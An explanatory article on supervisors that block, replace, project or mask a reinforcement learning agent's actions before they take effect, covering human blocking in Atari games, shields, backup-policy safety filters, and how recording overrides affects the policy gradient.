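# Human interventions that veto or redirect a reinforcement learning agent before it acts

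## Intervening before the action instead of correcting it afterwards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trying actions and observing the results. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, rather than being told which action was correct, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have trained programs this way to play board games and video games, control robots and tune particle accelerators. However, some actions do damage that no later adjustment can undo, and an agent that learns by trying actions may have to try these too. One remedy is to add a supervisor, either a person or a trusted program, that can stop or replace an action before it takes effect.

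### How the agent learns

*The Actor-Advisor* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated task in which a robot on a square table must plug itself into a charging station in the middle. The robot's state at each time step is its position and the direction it faces. Its three possible actions are going forward a little, turning left and turning right. It receives a reward of +100 for docking and −50 for falling off the table. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the robot docks, falls, or has used up 2,000 steps.

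The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that with a discount of one per cent per step, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. For example, a half-trained robot might go forward with probability 0.6, turn left with 0.3 and turn right with 0.1. Most machine learning uses a fixed set of data, but a reinforcement learning agent's own actions determine what data it learns from, as Anzalone (2026) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*.

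Policy gradient methods improve the policy directly. The policy is typically a neural network with adjustable weights θ, and after an episode the learning rule shifts those weights:

θ ← θ + η Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action aₜ in the state sₜ, Gₜ is the return that followed, η is a small step size, and ∇ gives the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm fastest. The rule raises the log-probability of every chosen action in proportion to the return that came after it. If the robot turned left and later docked, turning left in that state becomes more likely, and if it went forward and fell, going forward in that state becomes less likely. The rule doesn't identify which of several hundred actions led to the return, so it adjusts the probability of all of them, and only averaging over many episodes separates good actions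 from lucky ones. Practical versions reduce this noise by subtracting an estimate of the usual return in each state from Gₜ, so that an action gains probability only when the return was higher than usual.

The logarithm's slope at a probability p is 1/p, so the rule gives a rare action more weight when it occurs, which offsets its rarity. This works only if the policy itself chose the action, so policy gradient is on-policy, meaning it needs data from the policy it is updating. Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2018) call it "strongly on-policy" in *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*. A human override breaks this condition because the agent did not sample the executed action from its own policy. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, discards each batch of experience after one update. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a more robust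 relative, reuses each batch briefly but is also on-policy.

Off-policy methods can learn from actions that someone else chose. Q-learning, the standard example, estimates for each state and action the return expected from taking that action and then choosing as well as possible from then on. It updates this estimate using the action, the reward and the next state, regardless of who chose the action. Murphy lists human demonstrations among the usable sources of data.

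### The loop with a supervisor in it

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes how a person supervises an agent playing Atari video games. The agent observes the state and proposes an action. The supervisor sees both and either passes the action on or substitutes a safe one. The game responds to the executed action with a new state and a reward, and the agent learns from the record of that step. In this version, the supervisor also replaces the reward with a penalty whenever the agent proposes a catastrophic action, but a supervisor can use either blocking or penalties alone.

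A program can take over from the human supervisor. Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier, called a blocker, on stored human decisions, and it then replaced the person. On the charging table, the supervisor is a program from the start. A backup policy written by the designer makes the robot turn whenever it gets too close to an edge while facing it. Saunders and colleagues call their scheme agnostic about the learning algorithm because the intervention happens outside the agent. The blocking does work with any algorithm, but the learning rule may not remain valid. For a policy gradient agent, that depends on how actions the agent did not choose are recorded.

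Interventions differ in how much freedom they leave the agent. A veto forbids an action and lets the agent choose among the rest, as when a parent pulls a toddler's hand away from the stove and the toddler finds something else to do. A directive permits only one action, as when a police officer at a junction waves a driver to the left. Soft advice makes some actions more likely but rules none out, like a passenger's suggestion to take the motorway, which the driver can ignore. In a takeover, a person controls the agent directly for several steps, like a driving instructor who holds the wheel until the car has passed a cyclist.

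One can write advice to the table robot as three numbers, for going forward, turning left and turning right. A veto on going forward is 0, 1, 1, and a directive to turn left is 0, 1, 0. Soft advice might be 0.2, 0.6, 0.2. Policy shaping combines such advice with the agent's own policy by multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling the result. A zero prevents the agent from choosing an action, but a confident enough agent can outweigh soft advice and take a dangerous action anyway. For this reason, Plisnier and colleagues, in *The Actor-Advisor*, reserve directives for rules that the agent must obey and use soft advice for hints that may be wrong.

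### Why punishment comes too late

A more familiar way for a person to influence a learning agent is through its reward. The trainer watches the agent and adds a positive number to the reward when it does well and a negative number when it does badly. This requires no access to the channel between the agent and its environment, and it suits tasks in which mistakes do little harm. But the trainer can penalize a bad action only after the agent has taken it.

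Saunders and colleagues argue that a model-free agent, which learns without building a model to predict consequences, has no reason to avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one and met the bad result. A larger penalty strengthens the lesson, but the agent still learns it only after the mistake. The researchers tested whether a severe penalty would end the mistakes after a handful of them, using three games with a catastrophe defined for each. In Pong, for instance, the catastrophe was the agent's paddle entering a zone at the bottom of the screen. In Pong and in Road Runner, a cartoon chase, the penalty exceeded anything the agent could earn in a whole episode, so a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. Humans blocked the penalised agent's catastrophic actions for an initial period, after which nothing prevented it from taking them.

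An agent that was only penalised after catastrophes caused far fewer of them than an agent with no oversight, which caused more than ten thousand in each game. But its catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting, because the network stopped avoiding catastrophes as training continued and had to cause another one to relearn. Agents that remained under blocking had no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the ways to die were more varied, blocking cut the death rate by a factor of about 50 but did not eliminate deaths. Intervening before the action can therefore prevent catastrophes that punishment cannot, provided the supervisor recognises the danger in time.

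A supervisor can block an action only by reacting before the agent takes it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the usual delay of human feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The robot they trained made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so feedback arrived some 6 to 24 decisions late. An algorithm can correct for this delay by assigning the feedback to earlier steps, but a supervisor who reacts just as slowly can't block an action that has already happened. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down for the human supervisor, and they accept that this kind of oversight won't work for tasks that are inherently fast.

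Another weakness of feedback given after an action is that its meaning depends on what the trainer expects. MacGlashan and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to reach a goal and rate each step from −50 to 50. Every participant saw the dog make the same mediocre move at the start of the last episode, but the dog's earlier behaviour differed between participants. The move received an average rating of +9.8 from people who had watched the dog behave badly and −18.3 from people who had already seen the same mediocre behaviour. A learner that treats these ratings as ordinary reward therefore receives contradictory instructions about the same action in the same state. An override changes what happens regardless of how the agent interprets it, although what the agent should learn from being overruled is still open to dispute.

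Saunders and colleagues considered several other ways to protect against an agent's worst mistakes. The agent can make its errors in a simulator, but they judged accurate simulation of people infeasible for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks involving people. It can start by imitating a careful human, but any difference between its behavior and the human's may still lead to an unsafe action, and further reinforcement learning may introduce new ones. An agent with a good model of the world could in principle foresee a catastrophe without experiencing one, much as chemists avoid a dangerous compound to which nobody has ever been exposed. All of these could reduce how often a supervisor has to step in, but for model-free agents in complex settings, Saunders and colleagues saw no substitute for a human ready to intervene or an equally reliable automated supervisor.

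The idea of teaching a learner by telling it what to do goes back at least to the early 1990s, with *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Clouse and Utgoff, 1992). In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996), an observer watched a Q-learning agent and occasionally gave it suggestions in a simple programming language. In the 2000s, studies of human teachers showed that people want to tell the learner what to do even when they have no way to do so. The clearest case is *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), which asked 18 people to teach a simulated kitchen robot to bake a cake.

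Participants could send only positive or negative messages, which the instructions described as feedback. Yet 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. This makes no sense as a judgement of the robot's last action, and Thomaz and colleagues interpreted it as a hint about what to pick up next. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in a paper also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, modified the robot to accept guidance, and a second user study found significant improvements on several measures of learning.

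In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues treated a trainer's "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best, whereas earlier work had turned these labels into rewards. If the labels are correct 80 per cent of the time and an action has received two more "rights" than "wrongs", the basic calculation gives it a 94 per cent chance of being optimal. The trainer still labelled actions after the agent took them, so the labels could not prevent the first mistake. Plisnier and colleagues also combined two policies, but supplied the advice before the agent chose.

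### Harm, learning speed and human effort

Any scheme of this kind must balance the harm done during training, the speed at which the agent learns its task, and the human effort required. A supervisor who blocks every doubtful action keeps harm low, but may also block actions the agent needs to succeed. Saunders and colleagues faced this choice when they set the threshold at which their classifier blocks an action. They suggest starting with a very cautious threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and relaxing it until the agent can learn the game. More human labels would make the classifier better at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones, but would take more human time.

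Human effort is the hardest of the three to compare across studies, because researchers count it in different units. One unit is the message, counted each time the supervisor blocks, advises or punishes the agent. In a simulated maze of five rooms, Plisnier and colleagues compared 700 pieces of advice, given before the agent chose, with 10,000 punishments given afterwards. The advised agent ended up slightly better. A program acted as the teacher in both cases, so the result shows how much information the messages carried, not how tired a person would have been.

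The alternative is to count hours of watching, which can give a very different picture from counting interventions. To give the 10,000 punishments, the teacher had to watch far more than 10,000 steps, because good choices drew no punishment but still had to be watched. Counting pieces of advice can understate the work in the same way. In another run of the maze, the simulated teacher gave advice before one choice in twenty, about 1,000 times in all. That is light work for a person who checks in occasionally to speed up learning, but a person who is there to prevent accidents would have to watch all of the roughly 20,000 choices, because nobody knows in advance which ones will need advice.

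In the Pong experiment of Saunders and colleagues, the supervisor labelled only 120 catastrophic proposals, but this took nearly four and a half hours because there were 166 observations for each one and each observation took about 0.8 seconds to process. As the agent learns to avoid danger, the supervisor intervenes less often but has to watch for just as long. Recent work on physical robots has not removed this burden. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), systems that rely on human takeovers generally still leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction.

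## Choosing what to block and what to do instead

Before supervision begins, designers must decide which actions the supervisor will block and what will happen instead. If the blocking rule is so strict that the agent can't learn its task, they may be slow to notice, because nothing breaks.

### Forbidden actions and poor ones

An agent makes many mistakes early in training, and a supervisor should leave most of them alone. Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic only if the supervisor finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the very start of training. A car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it may not hit a pedestrian. On the charging table, the supervisor should block the agent from driving over the edge but let it turn in circles for 2,000 steps, since that only wastes an episode.

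In this scheme, whatever the person blocks counts as catastrophic, and nobody has to write down the forbidden actions. This suits tasks where people recognise danger more easily than they can define it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, instead write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what may happen over time. A rule can simply set a minimum water level in a tank, or it can govern a sequence of events, for example by requiring a valve to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. For a self-driving car, they would write rules about lanes, red lights and speed limits, and let the learning algorithm work out how to arrive quickly while driving smoothly. A program can enforce written rules at every step without tiring, but the rules cover only the dangers their author thought of.

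### Whether a last-moment change still helps

Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe locally avoidable if a change of course just before it would still prevent it. In Pong, for example, a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can move up. Losing a point often isn't locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier and the paddle can no longer reach the ball in time. To prevent that loss, an overseer would have to recognise a losing position long before the point ends, which takes skill at Pong. Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes in their experiments, so their overseers didn't need that skill.

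When an agent is moving fast, blocking its last action before a harm can be too late. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a very slow car can brake just before it reaches an obstacle, but a fast one can't. The fast car's supervisor has to block something earlier, such as the acceleration. In principle, a supervisor can prevent any harm this way, by intervening at the last state from which escape is still possible, but it is hard to know which state that is.

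### How much room a slow supervisor needs

The charging table is a square one unit on each side, and the robot advances 0.005 units with each forward step. It turns on the spot and has no momentum, so falling off is locally avoidable, meaning that the supervisor can prevent it by blocking only the last step forward. A program that checks each proposed action before it takes effect therefore needs a margin of about one step. A border 0.005 units wide along all four edges covers 2 per cent of the table.

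Now suppose that a person does the job and needs 0.8 seconds to respond, the average time per observation in the Pong experiment. In that time the robot takes eight steps and covers 0.04 units, so the person has to start intervening 0.04 units from the edge. The free interior shrinks to a square with sides of 0.92 units and an area of about 0.85. The guarded border takes up the remaining 15 per cent of the table.

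In general, a robot moving at speed v under a supervisor with response time t needs a margin d = vt, and the border covers a share of 1 − (1 − 2d)² of the table. With the same 0.8 seconds, the share grows quickly as the robot speeds up:

| Speed (units per second) | Margin (units) | Share of table in the guarded border |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 15% |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 29% |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 54% |
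| 0.40 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 0.625 | 0.50 | 100% |

The robot begins each episode 0.1 units from two edges, so at 0.2 units per second even its starting point lies inside the border. Plisnier and colleagues' backup policy for this robot reduces this problem by not interfering when the robot is driving through the border back towards the middle. A heavier machine would do worse than the table suggests, because braking distance grows with the square of speed and adds to the distance covered while the person responds.

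Alternatively, the robot can wait for approval before every step. The person then needs no more room than the program does, but each step takes 0.8 seconds instead of 0.1, so a full episode of 2,000 steps takes almost 27 minutes instead of just over three. Saunders and colleagues warn that slowing an environment this way may make learning impractically slow.

### Four ways to change an action

Once the supervisor has rejected an action, another must take its place. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods with hard safety guarantees into replacement, projection and masking. Saunders and colleagues also used the simpler method of making the agent choose again.

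Replacement swaps the agent's proposed action for a safe one, which need not resemble it. The substitute can be fixed in advance, come from a backup policy, or be chosen at random from the safe actions. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues always substituted "up". In Space Invaders, where the catastrophe was shooting one's own defensive barriers, their blocker kept the agent's movement and removed only the shot. Replacement works for discrete actions, such as the robot's three moves, and continuous ones, such as a steering angle, and requires only one known safe action in each state.

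Projection executes the safe action nearest to the proposed one. Suppose a steering command can range from −1 to 1 and only values between −0.4 and 0.4 are currently safe. A proposed 0.5 then becomes 0.4. This suits continuous actions, where distance has a clear meaning. Discrete actions often have no meaningful distance between them. Turning left, for example, is no closer to going forward than turning right is. Projection also requires the program to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could leave this problem without a solution, so the program needs a fallback method. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the boundary of the safe range, so the agent tries boundary actions unusually often, and these tend to leave it with few safe actions at the next step.

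Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. For discrete actions, this works like a veto. If the mask rules out going forward, for example, the half-trained robot's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The program has to check every action in every state the agent visits, which is easy with three actions, but it can't check each action individually in a continuous range. Krasowski and colleagues therefore map the full continuous range onto the safe part. In the steering example, a proposed 0.5 becomes 0.2, but a proposed 0.3, which was already safe, also shrinks to 0.12. Their version works only if the full range and the safe range are both boxes with the same centre.

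Making the agent choose again suits discrete actions, and Saunders and colleagues used it in Road Runner. If the agent's policy stays the same between attempts, the result matches masking exactly. When "forward" is rejected each time it comes up, the robot turns left three times as often as right. In Road Runner the agent also received a penalty for each rejected attempt, so its policy could change over time. An agent could get stuck if the blocker rejected everything, so Saunders and colleagues always allowed the action the blocker rated least likely to be catastrophic, which lets a dangerous action through when every action is dangerous.

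| Method | What the agent ends up doing | Discrete actions | Continuous actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A safe action of the supervisor's choosing | Yes | Yes |
| Projection | The nearest safe action | Rarely, for lack of a distance | Yes |
| Masking | Its own choice among the safe actions | Yes | Only for simple safe ranges |
| Choosing again | Its own next choice that passes | Yes | Poorly, since it may keep proposing near-identical unsafe values |

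Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement for continuous actions because it is the easiest method to implement, and it also did best on average in their benchmark. For discrete actions, masking is just as easy to implement and leaves more of the choice to the agent.

### Filtering the menu or correcting the choice

A safety filter is a program that checks every proposed action and changes the unsafe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues call theirs a shield, and they compute it before training from the written safety rule and a rough model of the environment. Their preemptive shield comes before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. Their post-posed shield comes after the agent and replaces only its unsafe choices.

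Removing unsafe actions before the agent chooses requires an agent that can accept a different list of actions at every step. Correcting the choice afterward works with any agent, even one that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. To make corrections less arbitrary, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank several actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and picks its own only if none of the ranked actions is safe. Another drawback of corrections is that they break the on-policy condition for policy gradient agents.

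Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre hot-water tank as an example to show how to compute a shield. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second and, when the inlet valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear on the valve. The agent's task is to find an energy-efficient way to run the tank.

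Checking only the next step fails here. Suppose the level is 95 litres and the agent proposes opening the valve. One second later the tank holds at most 97 litres, so the check passes. But the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, and if nobody draws water, the level could reach 99 litres and then 101. By the time the check detects a problem, the program can only overflow the tank or break the valve rule, so the valve should have stayed closed at 95 litres.

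The shield avoids this by treating the problem as a game against the environment. In each round the environment does anything the model allows, the controller picks an action, and the controller loses if the rule is broken. The program marks the losing states, then marks every state from which the environment can reach a marked state whatever the controller does. It repeats the second step until it finds no more. An action is safe only if it leads to an unmarked state however the environment behaves. For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

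Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could turn it into a violation, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. Both results depend on the model. If the model is too coarse, the shield blocks harmless actions. If water can flow into the tank faster than the maximum rate in the model, the tank can overflow even with the shield in place.

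Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, two grid mazes, a simulated car and the submarine game Seaquest. The car had to drive around a block without hitting a wall, and its shield's only input was which sides of the car had a wall within 60 pixels. The car moved 3 pixels per step, so this left at least 20 steps before a collision, and the car could turn through a right angle in 12. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield enforced its rules without changing the score. None of these tests involved a person, and the designers could describe the dangers in a few lines.

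### What a backup policy must guarantee

A supervisor that takes control near danger needs somewhere safe to take the agent. At minimum, every state the backup policy admits must have at least one safe action that leads to another admitted state. If that action can have several outcomes, all of them must be admitted states. An agent that starts in an admitted state can then stay in admitted states for the whole episode. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) uses the term "safe control invariant set" for a set of states with this property.

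The table robot meets the requirement because turning on the spot never takes it over an edge. For a moving vehicle, the obvious safe state is standing still, and the backup policy is to brake. The filter must then predict further ahead than the time the vehicle needs to stop at full braking. If the vehicle needs four seconds and the prediction covers three, the predicted path ends with the vehicle still moving, and nothing guarantees that the next second is safe.

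Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, review three filters built on this idea. Before every step, one of them, model predictive shielding, simulates a short path in which the vehicle follows the agent for one step and then switches to the backup policy. If the path stays safe and ends in a region where the backup policy can keep the vehicle indefinitely, the agent may act. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. Another filter, called gatekeeper, looks for the latest safe moment to switch. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the agent act in every state where model predictive shielding does.

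These filters can still intervene when there is no danger, because their test for safety is whether the backup manoeuvre would work. Suppose a car is about to steer safely around a stopped lorry, and its backup policy is to brake in its lane. If the car is too close to stop in time, the filter may reject the agent's plan even though it is safe. A better backup policy, such as one that can also swerve, reduces these needless overrides. Designers can also choose how early a filter intervenes. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a filter with a setting that trades the agent's performance against earlier intervention near the boundary.

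All of this requires a model of how the world responds to actions, but many reinforcement learning agents learn without one. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), lists no intrinsic guarantees for such model-free methods. The supervisor has to provide any guarantee, along with the knowledge behind it. Krasowski and colleagues add that the sensors must be accurate to within known limits, since a filter can't protect the robot from the edge if its estimate of the distance is wrong.

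### Wrapping any learner in a protocol

Abel and colleagues designed protocol programs to supervise agents that use any learning algorithm. A protocol program sits between the agent and its environment and controls everything that passes between them. It can change the agent's actions, the states the agent observes and the rewards it receives. A person writes the program or responds to its queries while it runs. Neither the program's design nor the person's role requires knowledge of how the agent works.

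Abel and colleagues illustrate blocking with a grid that contains lava pits. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −200 for entering lava. When it tries to move into lava, the program withholds the action from the real environment and returns the agent's current square as the next state, with a reward of −200 or lower. The agent then chooses again. It gets no sign that someone intervened, so it learns that the move brings a penalty and leaves it in place. In a small grid, the program can store each blocked combination of square and action in a list, and the person can stop watching once the list is complete. In larger worlds, a classifier must replace the list.

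One experiment used Catcher, a simplified relative of Pong, with an added speed limit for the paddle. Breaking the limit counted as a catastrophe. The agent learned by trust region policy optimization, a policy gradient method. The researchers ran 16 trials with the protocol and compared them with an unprotected agent that received a large negative reward whenever it broke the limit. After 400,000 actions, the unprotected agent performed almost as well as the protected one. But its total return over all of training was about five times worse, because it learned to obey the limit by breaking it and being penalized.

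The second experiment blocked an action that was merely poor. In a 10-by-10 grid, a taxi had to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. The program stopped the taxi from dropping the passenger anywhere else and applied a small penalty of 0.01 for trying. This removed many pointless situations from the agent's search. Q-learning collected more reward with the rule than without it. R-MAX, an algorithm that builds a model and explores systematically, gained even more and effectively solved the task within a few episodes.

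A program did the blocking in both experiments because Abel and colleagues judged that using a person would take too much work and slow training. The results show that two kinds of learner can cope with blocked actions and unexplained repeats of the same state, but the experiments didn't test how well a person would do the blocking.

### Whether the best policy survives

A supervisor who blocks actions that look poor may block the best one by mistake. Abel and colleagues give a rule that prevents this if the supervisor can estimate the return from each action, assuming perfect play afterwards, to within β. The supervisor should block only actions whose estimates are more than 2β below the highest estimate. The best action's estimate is at most β too low and any other action's is at most β too high, so the best action can't fall more than 2β below the highest estimate and is never blocked.

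By the same reasoning, the true return of an action the rule allows can be at most 4β below the best. This worst case occurs when the person underrates the best action by β and overrates a bad one by β, and the bad one falls just within the 2β allowance. On the charging table, ignoring discounting, docking is worth 100 and falling is worth −50, a difference of 150. The rule is therefore certain to block a fall even if the person's estimates are off by as much as 37 points.

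Abel and colleagues state the 4β limit for the agent's entire future return, but their proof covers only a single bad action followed by optimal ones. An agent that makes such a mistake at every step could lose as much as 400β if future rewards are discounted by one per cent per step.

Under a safety rule, the best permitted policy may be worse than the best policy overall, and the designer accepts the difference. Alshiekh and colleagues show that an agent and its shield together form an ordinary learning problem. An algorithm that normally converges on the best policy will therefore converge on the best one the rule permits, if the agent can observe whatever the shield tracks, such as how long a valve has been open. In practice, however, the agent in the larger of their two mazes found the shortest route only when it submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for corrections.

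A rule can also depend on how the agent reached a state. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, imagines a wheeled robot that is likely to break down if it turns right twice in a row. Banning right turns in certain places could permanently prevent the robot from finding the best route. If the rule bans only the second of two consecutive right turns, the robot can still try every action in every place and learn what each is worth, provided it can get there without having just turned right.

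Not every rule of this kind is so harmless. Chen considers a four-by-four grid in which the agent may move right only after two consecutive moves up, so it can never try moving right in the lower two rows. Chen gives an exact test for whether a rule preserves the best policy, but it applies only to known environments in which each action always has the same result. The test also defines the best policy as the one that would be best without the rule. If that policy includes two right turns in a row, the robot can learn it under supervision but can't safely follow it until someone repairs the motor.

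### Signs of a bad rule

An agent under an overcautious rule may stop doing anything useful. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stands at the side of the road forever because its safety check allows nothing else. The car has no accidents, and its intervention rate may be close to zero because it proposes nothing that needs blocking. Both figures look good, so the problem is visible only in the car's lack of progress on the task.

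Saunders and colleagues saw a milder form of this in Space Invaders. The agent starts on the left of the screen, and after being penalised for trying to shoot the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier for many episodes. The overseer therefore could not collect examples of it trying to shoot the other two barriers. The researchers solved this by starting some episodes in the centre and others on the right.

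A designer can check for problems before training by mapping the states in which the filter would leave the agent's action unchanged. Kim and colleagues use such maps to compare filters, and a larger area means fewer overrides. The mapped area should include the goal and at least one route to it. The original table meets this condition easily because the charging station is in the middle. If the designer moved the station to within 0.03 units of an edge, with its socket facing inwards, the robot would have to drive towards the edge to dock. A program with a margin of 0.005 units would let it dock, but a person who needs a margin of 0.04 units would turn it away every time.

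The robot would then never fall and never dock, so every episode would end with a return of zero. The policy gradient rule multiplies each weight change by the return, so the weights would never change. This would look like slow learning, but more training would not help. The designer would have to slow the robot down near the station until the person's margin was narrower than the gap between the station and the edge.

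## Recording an override so that the policy gradient stays valid

Even if a supervisor blocks the right actions, recording the overrides incorrectly can spoil the training of a policy gradient agent. The learning rule uses the action recorded at each step, the probability of that action and the return that followed. After an override, the record could contain either the proposed or the executed action, and more than one probability could be paired with it. Some combinations give a correct gradient, while others change the weights in ways that don't improve the policy.

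### Where the derivation relies on the agent's own choice

The problem is easiest to see in a task with a single decision. The policy gives action a the probability π(a), and the action earns the reward r(a). The expected return is

J(θ) = Σₐ π(a) r(a)

The rewards don't depend on the weights θ, so only the probabilities change when the weights do:

∇J = Σₐ r(a) ∇π(a)

The slope of a logarithm gives ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a) / π(a), so π(a) ∇log π(a) can replace ∇π(a):

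∇J = Σₐ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a)

This is an average over the agent's own action probabilities. The agent can therefore estimate it by acting N times and averaging the results:

∇J ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ r(aᵢ) ∇log π(aᵢ), where the agent draws each aᵢ from π

The first three equations are algebra, so only the last depends on who picks the action. If someone other than the agent picks it, so that actions occur with probabilities b(a) instead of π(a), the average approaches Σₐ b(a) r(a) ∇log π(a), which in general is not the gradient of the expected return.

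The probability of a longer episode is the product of the agent's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next state. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on θ, so they drop out when we take the gradient, which leaves the policy gradient rule. A supervisor whose behaviour doesn't depend on θ can be counted as part of the environment, so its terms drop out too.

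### One override, four records

Suppose an agent chooses action a1 with probability 0.9 and action a2 with probability 0.1. Action a1 returns 2 and a2 returns 1. A supervisor forces a2 every time, so the return is always 1.

The agent's network produces a raw score, called a logit, for each action, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If a2 is the recorded action, the slope of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If a1 is recorded instead, the slope of a1's log-probability with respect to a2's logit is −0.1.

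Without the supervisor, the gradient for a2's logit would be 0.9 × 2 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 = −0.09. The negative sign is correct because a2 is worth less and should become less likely. With the supervisor, the return is 1 whatever the agent proposes, so the gradient of the supervised return is 0.

If the record pairs the executed action, a2, with the probability the agent's own policy gives it, 0.1, the update is 1 × 0.9 = +0.9 every time. This pushes the agent hard towards the worse action, because the rule treats a2 as the agent's own rare choice and gives it the extra weight that rare choices get.

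If the executed action is recorded with an importance weight, each update is multiplied by π(a)/b(a), the agent's probability of choosing the action divided by the probability that it is executed. Here the weight is 0.1/1, which shrinks the update to +0.09. That is still the wrong sign for an agent acting alone. The true value is −0.09, the sum of +0.09 from a2 and −0.18 from a1, but a1 never occurs under this supervisor, so the update omits the −0.18.

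**The record can hold the action the agent proposed and the agent's own probability of choosing it.** The learning rule then receives that action and the return that followed, as if the supervisor were part of the environment. The recorded action is a1 nine times in ten, giving an update of −0.1, and a2 one time in ten, giving an update of +0.9. The average update is 0, which is correct, and the standard deviation is 0.3.

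**One option is to record the executed action with its probability under the mixed policy.** Policy shaping forms this policy by combining the agent's probabilities with the supervisor's advice, here 0 for a1 and 1 for a2. This gives a2 a probability of 1 whatever the logits are, so its log probability stays at 0 when the weights change, and the update is exactly 0. *The Actor-Advisor*, by Plisnier and colleagues, derives this result for any directive and shows that uniform advice, which favours no action, leaves the ordinary policy gradient unchanged.

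| What the record holds | Update to a2's logit | Whose return it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Executed action, agent's own probability | +0.9 every time | Nobody's |
| Executed action, importance weight | +0.09 every time | The agent's alone, but only if every action it might take also occurs |
| Proposed action, agent's own probability | 0 on average, standard deviation 0.3 | The agent's and supervisor's together |
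| Executed action, mixed policy's probability | 0 every time | The agent's and supervisor's together |

Drawing actions from one set of probabilities and scoring them with another invalidates the policy gradient. Overriding the agent doesn't invalidate it by itself, since the supervisor behaves identically in all four cases.

### Why a baseline hides the error

Practical algorithms usually subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, from each return. In the example every return is 1, so an exact baseline is also 1, and even the first record gives an update of 0. A designer who tested only this case would conclude that the record was harmless.

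The error reappears when the supervisor intervenes on only some steps. If it forces a2 on a random half of them, the gradient of the supervised return for a2's logit is −0.045, half the unsupervised value, because the agent's own choice is executed on only half the steps. With an exact baseline of 1.45, scoring executed actions under the agent's own policy gives about −0.25, more than five times the correct size.

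As the agent's probability of choosing a2 approaches zero, so does the correct gradient. The faulty gradient stays near −0.25 because the supervisor keeps producing a2 and the rule keeps treating it as a poor choice by the agent, so the logit falls without limit. PPO restricts how far one batch of experience can move the policy, but the next batch pushes the logit down again. This may be what Plisnier and colleagues observed in 2018. They mention in a footnote, without figures, that even PPO diverged in their tests when "the slightest amount of off-policy directives" overrode it.

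### Importance weights and the actions that never occur

Importance weighting is the standard correction for data that another policy produced. It requires coverage, which means that every action the agent might choose must have some chance of occurring in the data. A safety supervisor deliberately violates this condition by blocking forbidden actions, so the data don't show what would follow them. Without those outcomes, importance weighting can't estimate how the agent would perform alone.

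When coverage barely holds, the estimate is right on average but very noisy. Suppose the supervisor forces a2 nine times in ten and otherwise lets the agent choose. Action a1 now occurs on 9 per cent of steps and gets a weight of 0.9/0.09 = 10. The average update is −0.09, the correct value, but it combines rare updates of −2 with frequent ones of about +0.1. The standard deviation is 0.60, against 0.33 for an agent without a supervisor, so the supervised agent would need more than three times as many steps for the same precision.

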